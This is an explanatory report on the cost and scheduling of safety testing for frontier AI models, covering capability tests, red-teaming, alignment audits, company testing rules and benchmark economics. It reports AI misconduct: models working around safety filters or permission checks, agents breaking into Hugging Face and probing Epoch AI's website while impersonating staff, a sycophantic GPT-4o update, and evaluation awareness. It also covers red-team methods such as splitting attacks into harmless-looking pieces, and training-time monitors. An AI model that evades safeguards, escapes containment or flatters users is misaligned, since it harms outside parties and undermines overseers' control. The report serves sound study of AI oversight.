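# The cost of safety-testing each new AI model as releases come faster

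## What developers test before a release, and which costs recur

Before an AI model is released to the public, safety testers check whether it can do dangerous things, whether its safeguards hold and whether it pursues goals that it should not. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, do most of this testing themselves. Outside testers do the rest, including private groups such as METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. When the model comes out, the developer publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

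Developers do much of this testing because they promised to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks, the earliest from September 2023. Nine of the twelve policies specify when the company will test its models, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. A company with such a policy cannot rely on thorough tests of one model, because the same questions apply to each new version.

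### Four testing jobs

In an automated capability test, the model attempts a set of tasks and software grades most of the attempts. METR's measurement of "time horizons" is a well-known example. METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. They adjust the scaffold on a small practice set to bring out the model's abilities, and this preparation is called elicitation. They then launch six runs of every task, about 1,000 in all. The runs should in theory take a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair,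 and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures before others do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, describes a typical case. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It found no universal method for getting past the safeguards, but reported 11 possible breaks, and someone then had to read the transcripts. In one, the model had only found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the attackers had split the job into pieces that each looked harmless. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, and all four needed help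 from a second, weaker model.

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. The nearest thing in the same card is a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a language model specialist, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell those of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. No team worked without the model, so the organisers asked the participants for their opinion instead, and seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible without it. Such opinions are weaker evidence than a control group, but much cheaper to collect.

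The remaining job, the alignment audit, investigates whether the model has harmful or hidden tendencies. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, monitored its own staff's use of the model, and examined the model's internal computations. In the behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, the previous release, and better than Claude Mythos 5. Through the monitoring, Anthropic found that in under 0.01% of the outputs covered, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check to finish a user's task. It is hard to say when an audit is complete. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. One reason it gave was evaluation awareness, a model's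 recognition that it is being tested.

Outside testers repeat part of this work. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran three tests of research ability, and relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

### One test round in full

A test round is all the safety testing done on one model version. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages, which shows how much a round now covers. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

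| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Red-teaming by chemistry and biology experts; the 16-hour exercise; automated biology tests; signs that the model could automate AI research; METR's findings |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Four automated tests of finding and exploiting software flaws; how much harmful use the safeguards block; outside attacks on the safeguards |
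| Harmful requests | 18 | Answers to harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages; child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
| Agents | 13 | Misuse of the model as a coding or computer-use agent; simulated influence campaigns; attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads |
| Alignment | 49 | The behavioural audit; monitoring of staff use; a review of training data; honesty tests; inspection of the model's internals; tests of its ability to evade oversight |
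| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances and preferences |
| General capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks in programming, mathematics, science, office work and health care |

Leaving out the last two parts, which are not safety tests in the sense used here, about 125 pages remain. Alignment is considerably longer than any other part. The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows much the same plan. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long review of each card, found so much of it familiar that he covered mainly what was new. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he saw "no meaningful differences" from earlier cards in the section on training. OpenAI works in a similar way. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests, some of them from human red-teamers.

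### Four kinds of cost

Building a test is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once no matter how many models are tested with it. It is often the largest cost. METR had to hire professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its time-horizon tasks against the clock, because it had no other way to know how hard the tasks were. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, quotes two people who build tests. Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI put the cost of running one test on one model at between $1,000 and $10,000. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that developing tests cost far more. These estimates are two years old and cover the tests of that time.

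Running tests is a recurring cost that developers pay for each model version. Each test needs many runs because results vary. Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the model has to turn known browser crashes into working attacks, takes 250 runs, and a test of whether the model refuses to help with malicious programming takes 1,220. Anthropic also generally tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. When it improved its automated attacker for this round by adding tasks and tightening the isolation of the test environment, it reran the evaluation on the new model and three older ones because the old scores were no longer comparable.

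Developers have to pay to build a new test when an old one saturates, meaning that models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules out danger. The Firefox test is close to saturation. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, produced a full attack in 221 of the 250 runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 245, which leaves a better model only five more runs to gain. METR's current tasks no longer give reliable measurements above a length of 16 hours. Anthropic has retired one cybersecurity test because it was saturated. On the company's simulated influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 scored so near the ceiling that Anthropic could not decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and it is now developing a new version of that test.

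A developer can also avoid this cost by dropping tests. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now judges the risk from that skill chiefly by how far the model can replace its own researchers in daily work. It acknowledges that it is less confident in this judgement than it was in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

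Delay to release does not add up the way the other costs do. If several testing jobs run side by side, the slowest one determines the delay, and a developer can begin some of them before training ends. Anthropic did this with much of its biology red-teaming, using an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training, partly because a model that refuses to answer would look less capable than it is. The drawback is that the snapshot is not quite the model that customers get. Some jobs still have a minimum length, however much the developer is willing to spend. METR, for example, had 10 business days, which is two calendar weeks.

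### The pace of releases

OpenAI's main releases of 2023 were GPT-4 in March and GPT-4 Turbo in November, eight months apart. At the end of 2024, Pillay wrote that leading companies were bringing out more capable models "every few months". Since GPT-5, OpenAI has released a new version about every eight weeks. METR logged its measurement of GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released versions 5.1 to 5.6 in between, some of them specialised for programming, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. That is seven new versions in thirteen months, not counting other variants.

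Anthropic's dated releases from 2026 give a similar figure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and the one for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the 5.2 versions on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The gaps between these releases are 63, 45, 39 and 69 days, an average of 54.

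Anthropic released other models besides those five. Opus 4.7 was on the market by May, and Opus 4.8 by June, when Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared it with Fable 5 on speed and price. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 also came out during the year. Counting each Fable and Mythos pair once, Anthropic released at least nine versions between January and mid-November 2026. This count slightly understates the testing, because the two products in a pair have different safeguards and Anthropic has to test the general-access safeguards separately from the underlying model.

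METR's log shows only roughly how often Google releases models. METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, ten weeks later. Those are the dates of METR's measurements, which can trail a release, so the interval between the releases may have been different. By 1 September Google's models included Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the rivals that the Fable 5.1 card compares on resistance to hidden instructions.

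METR, an outside tester, has already fallen behind. In May 2026 it said it had no time horizon for three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and that it may skip some releases entirely because its capacity is limited.

### What shorter intervals do to the cost

The pace of releases affects both the yearly cost of a test and its cost per model. If a test has a fixed cost *b* to build and a recurring cost *r* to run on each model version, and a developer releases *n* versions a year and has to build or rebuild the test *k* times a year, the yearly cost is *kb* + *nr* and the cost per model is *kb*/*n* + *r*.

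In a hypothetical example, a test costs $300,000 to build and $10,000 to run on each model. A developer that releases four models a year and builds the test once spends $340,000, or $85,000 per model. With twelve releases and still one build, the yearly cost rises to $420,000, but the cost per model falls to $35,000 because more models share the building cost. If the test saturates three times as fast, the developer builds it three times, which raises the yearly cost to $1,020,000 and the cost per model back to $85,000.

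Shorter intervals between releases always multiply the cost of running tests. Whether tests also need rebuilding sooner depends on how much progress each release makes. If each release is as large a step as before, a test survives the same number of releases, so it lasts a third as long when releases come three times as often. If the developer is splitting the same yearly progress into smaller releases, the test lasts as many months as before.

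The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June, Opus 5 scored 160.7 in July and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in September. Each score lies inside the error range of the other two, which suggests that the gains between releases were small. Over the same twelve weeks, however, scores on the Firefox test rose most of the remaining way to its maximum. When scores are already near a test's maximum, even small gains can leave it unable to measure further improvement.

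The cost per model does not go up in either version of the example. It would go up only if *r* grew, through longer tasks, more runs or more specialists for each version, or if tests wore out after fewer releases than they used to. There are signs that *r* is growing. The 16-hour exercise for Mythos 5.1 had one scenario and nine participants who gave their view of the model's help. For Mythos 5.2, ten weeks later, the passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe two scenarios with 16 participants each. But Anthropic also reserves the right to leave out uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, which would make those models cheaper to test than the ones before them. The cost per model may be rising for some of the four jobs, while for others only the number of models is rising.

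## Deciding which releases and updates need testing

The yearly cost of safety testing depends on how many model versions a developer tests, which depends on what it counts as a version. Besides releasing new named models, developers retrain models that are already on sale, make smaller copies of them, give them new tools, and let their own staff use models that customers cannot. Each time, the developer has to choose between a full test round, a quick check and no new testing.

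### Seven kinds of change

A new training run is the clearest case for testing, because nobody can be sure beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. Further training of an existing model matters more than it used to. OpenAI explains in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that advances in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so OpenAI can release better models more often.

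Smaller copies of a model usually need less testing. Developers make them by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) or quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). The copy is normally weaker than the original, so if the original passed its safety tests, those results should cover the copy too.

A higher reasoning setting lets a model compute for longer on each answer but does not change the model. OpenAI tests at the highest setting available, so it should need a new test only when it adds a higher one. New tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, also leave the model unchanged, but they increase what it can do.

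A silent update replaces the model behind a live product without a new name. It is technically just further training, but it has no launch date to set a deadline for testing. The remaining case is a model that only the company's staff use but that may have access to the company's code and computers.

### Three company rules

Anthropic's earlier rule, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was the most mechanical. Staff first assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if either its "Effective Compute", measured with automated tests in risky areas, had risen at least fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it anyway.

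Effective compute expresses a gain in test scores as an amount of computing power. If a model has improved as much as its predecessor would have with twice the training computation, its effective compute has doubled, whether the gain came from more computation or better methods. Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question. It used calendar time for gains from elicitation because it had no more precise way to measure them.

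Both conditions are measured from the last fully tested model, so small gains add up. Suppose a developer releases a version every eight weeks, each with a 1.5-fold gain over the one before. The gains over the last fully tested model are then 1.5-, 2.25-, 3.4- and 5.1-fold, so the fourth version passes the limit. It also arrives 32 weeks after the last full assessment, which is more than six months. The developer would therefore do one full assessment for every four releases. Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month, or half of an eight-week release interval.

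In 2026 Anthropic tested more often than this rule would have required. Claude Opus 5, for example, got its own system card even though it came only weeks after Claude Mythos 5 and was about as capable. Anthropic has since moved to a newer policy with periodic Risk Reports.

OpenAI's rule depends on how close a model is to being dangerous. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which OpenAI requires stronger protection, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. OpenAI lists four examples of deployments that qualify:

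- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only its staff use
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it
- incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in ability

The last example is hard to apply because OpenAI has to run some tests to find out whether a gain is unexpectedly large. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides. A footnote adds that models distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from a model below the "High" threshold will not ordinarily need additional safety measures. That exemption probably covers fewer models now than it did in 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary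 evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. The footnote does not exempt versions derived from such a model.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind carries out a "critical capability assessment", its full set of tests for dangerous abilities, before the first external release of a new frontier model. It can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. After further training, staff compare the new version with the last one that was fully assessed, looking at features such as size, origin and benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and that gain could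 undermine the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main danger levels, so that it can notice a model getting close before a later version reaches one of those levels between full assessments. Without this margin, it would be hard to justify skipping the full assessment for smaller updates. The company may test more often or adjust the margin if progress is faster than it assumed.

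Among the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not specify when or how often to test.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act also refers to new and substantially modified models. "Substantially" is vaguer than Anthropic's thresholds of a fourfold rise or six months.

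SB 53 leaves much of the detail to the companies. According to the passage METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore chooses its own trigger for testing and is then legally required to follow it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Every six months it also decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will not update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if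 the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

These exceptions matter more as releases speed up. If a new version comes out every eight weeks, about half of all possible review dates will fall less than a month before the release of a more capable model. By the time a model's first six-month review is due, OpenAI will usually have released three newer versions.

### One update under each rule

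The rules can give conflicting results for the same update. Suppose a hypothetical developer fully tested a model in January and found its hacking ability not far below the danger threshold. In April, the developer trains the model further and puts the new version into its product under the old name. The new version does as well on hacking tests as the original would have with twice the training computation.

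Under Anthropic's earlier rule, the developer does not have to repeat the full assessment, because the gain is twofold rather than fourfold and only three months have passed. Under OpenAI's rule, it has to test, because a model that was close to the threshold and then improved has a plausible chance of crossing it. Under Google DeepMind's rule, staff would compare the two versions and find a material gain. They would repeat the full assessment if the company had accepted the January model because it was still below the threshold, since the gain would undermine that reason. In California, the developer would have to decide whether the update is a substantial modification and, if so, publish a report.

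If the January model had been far below the threshold, the developer could have skipped the full tests under all three company rules. If the update had come in August, Anthropic's rule would have required a full assessment even without a measurable gain, because more than six months would have passed.

The table applies the company rules to all seven kinds of change.

| Change | Anthropic (2025 rule) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
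|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Quick check, then full tests if the gain is fourfold or six months have passed | Tests for every frontier model headed for release | Full assessment before the first external release |
| Further training | Same as for a new run | Tests if the gain is unexpectedly large or a threshold is within reach | Comparison with the last assessed version, then perhaps a full assessment |
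| Smaller copy | Same as for a new run | Usually nothing extra if the original was below High | Optional comparison if the copy is behind the frontier |
| Higher reasoning setting | Probably counts towards the six months | Original tests should cover it | Original tests should allow for it |
| New tools | Count towards the six months | Tests if the tools make the earlier reports out of date | Original tests should allow for likely tools |
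| Silent update | Same as further training | Same as further training | Same as further training |
| Internal use only | Same as for a released model | Tests for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Extra safeguards for high-risk uses, once the model reaches certain levels |

### What the rules miss

All three company rules focus mainly on gains in ability, but further training can also make a model behave worse without making it more capable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

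OpenAI had tested the update, and the results looked good in both its automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy.

None of the three capability rules would have caught this. OpenAI's framework concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and excessive flattery does not bring a model closer to those thresholds. A developer that wants to catch such changes needs to run a set of behaviour tests on every update, however small. That adds to the recurring cost, because updates can far outnumber named releases. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year.

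Developers can also exempt a model by how they label it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A day later it published the current version of its Preparedness Framework and promised, in the accompanying *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". The promise does little for a model like GPT-4.1, because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models.

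Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Until a company publishes a card, outsiders cannot check what it tested, even though people are already using the model. A missing or late card does not prove that the company skipped its tests.

### Testing before the company uses the model

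Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the right point to test models. In his view, a smart misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, will do harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios published the article a week after OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

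Whether Hobbhahn is right depends on the kind of harm. For misuse by the public, a test before release is early enough, because outsiders cannot get help with a biological weapon from a model that only the developer's staff can use. But a misaligned model needs only tools and a network connection to cause harm, and it may have both during training, so a test before release may come too late.

Google DeepMind's framework requires protections against misuse only for external releases, but its protections against misaligned models also apply to high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research.

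Companies have not always completed outside testing before using a model internally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, surveyed companies and published their answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One company said outside testers finished only after it had deployed the model broadly to its own staff. Another said outside tests of scheming, situational awareness and cyberattack ability came before internal deployment.

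Testing unfinished models also creates more chances for an accident unless the developer can contain them. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than its builders. The developer also still has to test the final version, so tests during training add to the total cost.

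A safety buffer is a cheaper alternative for some risks. The outside critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends one for companies that are unwilling to delay a release, on the grounds that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to finish them before launch. The developer assumes that a model is more capable than its scores suggest, by a margin that allows for better elicitation later. It can then skip or postpone some tests with little risk of failing to notice that the model has crossed a threshold. But a buffer does not answer Hobbhahn's objection, because it gives no information about whether the model is misaligned.

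OpenAI has since moved towards Hobbhahn's position. In August 2026 it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

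OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running the model) that it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At 20%, a training run with $50 million of monitored inference would need another $10 million for monitoring.

The changes also delayed work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, a quarter of its usual eight-week release interval. It put its largest planned run on hold and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Part of the delay was for one-off repairs after the breach, so delays should be shorter in a normal year. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI described the measures as more than a reaction to that incident.

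If a developer with nine versions a year tests each one three times during training as well as before release, it pays for 36 rounds of testing instead of nine, although the early rounds can be lighter. The cost of monitoring during training grows with the amount of computation rather than the number of versions, so splitting the same training into more releases does not raise it.

Internal use can also provide material for later tests. After a model took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI built new evaluations from those failures.

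In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a much earlier trigger in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to turn the documentation guidelines into a fixed practice. The cost will depend largely on whether it has to write the documentation once for each run or again each time a run resumes. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described separate safeguards for each stage. It isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

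## Running automated capability tests

Automated capability tests are the easiest part of a test round to repeat, because software does most of the work. They still take much longer than the computing alone requires. METR describes its time-horizon measurement in enough detail to show what takes up the extra days.

### One measurement from start to finish

METR starts by getting access to the model. If the model is unreleased, staff set up access controls and deal with anything new in the developer's API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the model. If anyone can download the model, staff look for a company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the requests, because the test tasks are private.

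The next step is elicitation, which begins with choosing a scaffold. The options include simple general-purpose scaffolds, such as ReAct, and products that developers built around their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Staff then fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as when the scaffold cannot read the format of the model's commands. They do this on the practice tasks because tuning the scaffold on the real test would inflate the score.

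In the full test, the model attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each run. Models can be inconsistent. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

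Repeated runs matter even more in tests for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model produces a working attack on one attempt in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing this ability, and even six runs have a 53% chance of missing it.

The runs should take a day, but staff have to repeat some of them because of breakdowns and faulty tasks. Other testers have the same trouble. Roughly 40% of runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, two public tests for agents, had errors in the test environment, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

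After the runs finish, staff check whether the token limit was high enough, since a model that ran out of tokens may look weaker than it is. They also look for cheating, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. Staff then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it, and use the curve to find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

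The process takes one or two weeks, or longer, mainly because the steps depend on one another. The full test cannot start until the scaffold works, and the reviewers cannot finish until the last restarted run is done. Faster computing would help little, since finishing the runs in half a day would save METR only half a day.

Better software can save more time. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a shared system that cut their evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the runs across hundreds of virtual machines. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for large-scale testing, for others to use, including at least one government unit. With either tool, people still have to read suspicious transcripts.

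Some tests also take a minimum amount of time to run. In RE-Bench, which supplies some of METR's tasks, the model works on each machine learning problem for up to eight hours, and it spends much of that time waiting for smaller models to train. MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test made from 75 online machine learning competitions, allows 24 hours for each. A tester can run the competitions at the same time, but the test still takes a day.

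### What the runs cost

The cost of an automated test on one model is roughly:

tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token, plus grading, plus human review

Developers do not publish what they spend on tests for dangerous abilities, so the best available figures come from general benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers nine such benchmarks, in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and Stroebl tested nine models in 21,730 runs, which used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. Each run averaged about 115,000 tokens and $1.84, or $16 per million tokens.

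Testing each model therefore cost about $4,400. The testers ran each task only once per combination of model and scaffold. With eight runs per task, the cost would be about $36,000 per model, or $4,000 per benchmark. This is within the range Tamay Besiroglu gave in 2024.

Testing a frontier model can cost much more than the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of running all the tasks once on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The median costs add up to about $790 and the highest to about $7,630. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting. At $32 each, METR's 1,000 runs would cost $32,000.

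The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups described by Hugging Face, found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. Safety testers who want to see a model's full ability may have to try several scaffolds, and cannot assume that the most expensive one is the strongest.

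Grading is cheap when software can check the answers, but some tests need a language model to read the work. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce the findings of 20 machine learning papers, using 8,316 grading criteria. The attempts cost about $8,000 with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Grading them costs another $1,320 with a small model or about $16,600 with o1, which is about twice the cost of the attempts.

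| Test | What the model does in one evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven machine learning problems for up to 8 hours each | $140 to $840 for hardware alone |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Writes code for 20 papers but does not run it | About $4,200 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
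| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 papers in full | About $9,500 |

The prices in the table, from Hugging Face, cover a single pass. Eight passes of PaperBench would cost over $75,000, which an academic group may not be able to afford but is trivial for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Staff time probably limits testing at such a company more than the cost of the runs does.

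### Longer tasks and human comparisons

Tests have to get harder as models improve, which in practice usually means using longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest update that the length of task frontier models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest tasks in a test would have to grow about tenfold in a year to keep up. Longer tasks use more tokens per run, take longer to finish and leave longer transcripts to check.

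Timing human experts also costs more when the tasks are longer. If three people attempt each task at $100 an hour, timing an eight-hour task costs $2,400 and timing a 40-hour task costs $12,000. Thirty 40-hour tasks would cost $360,000, ten times the cost of running all nine leaderboard benchmarks on one model with eight runs per task. The tester has to pay this again whenever it replaces the tasks.

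Testers can save money by estimating how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

Estimated human times seem good enough for following a trend, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, which is what most safety policies call for. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed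 human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

### Replacing saturated tests

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the estimate depends on the few hard ones left, and small decisions in the analysis begin to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

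METR's own tests quickly became too easy for the strongest models. Most of the tasks that determined its original horizons took people eight hours or less. When METR introduced an expanded set in January 2026, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were beyond the latest models (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the expanded set as already "nearly saturated". METR replaced it in November, after about ten months, and for much of that time it could not measure the strongest models properly.

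People still have to build the replacement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", Faisal reports, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. If models learn to design good tests, the fixed cost of building them could fall a long way, but somebody would have to check that a model had not built in weaknesses that another model could exploit.

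A high benchmark score does not always reflect a model's ability. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Testers can guard against this by using private tasks, but they have to write those tasks and keep them secret.

The most realistic cybersecurity tests are expensive to build because they require software flaws that nobody has published. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, for a harder version of a popular test in which the model has to find and exploit such flaws, known as zero-days. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days on the market, where one costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments are rival bidders. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million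 to $2 million before the first run, and it would lose value whenever someone else published one of the flaws.

One frontier company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would save the purchase price, but it would have a model with hacking skills probe systems whose owners have not agreed to take part.

### Secure test environments

Testers have to contain a capable agent even when they do not intend it to affect anything outside the test. In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, agents in an alignment evaluation run by Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website, attempted exploits on it and impersonated Epoch AI staff, but did not reach any private data.

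Better isolation takes staff time to build and maintain, and it can change the results. A model without internet access cannot look up documentation or download tools, so it may do worse than it would for a real attacker. The tester then has to copy the useful parts of the internet into the test environment or accept a less realistic test.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer needs to test a model without its safeguards to learn what it could do if they failed, and with them to learn whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish both sets of results, and finds that most reported only one.

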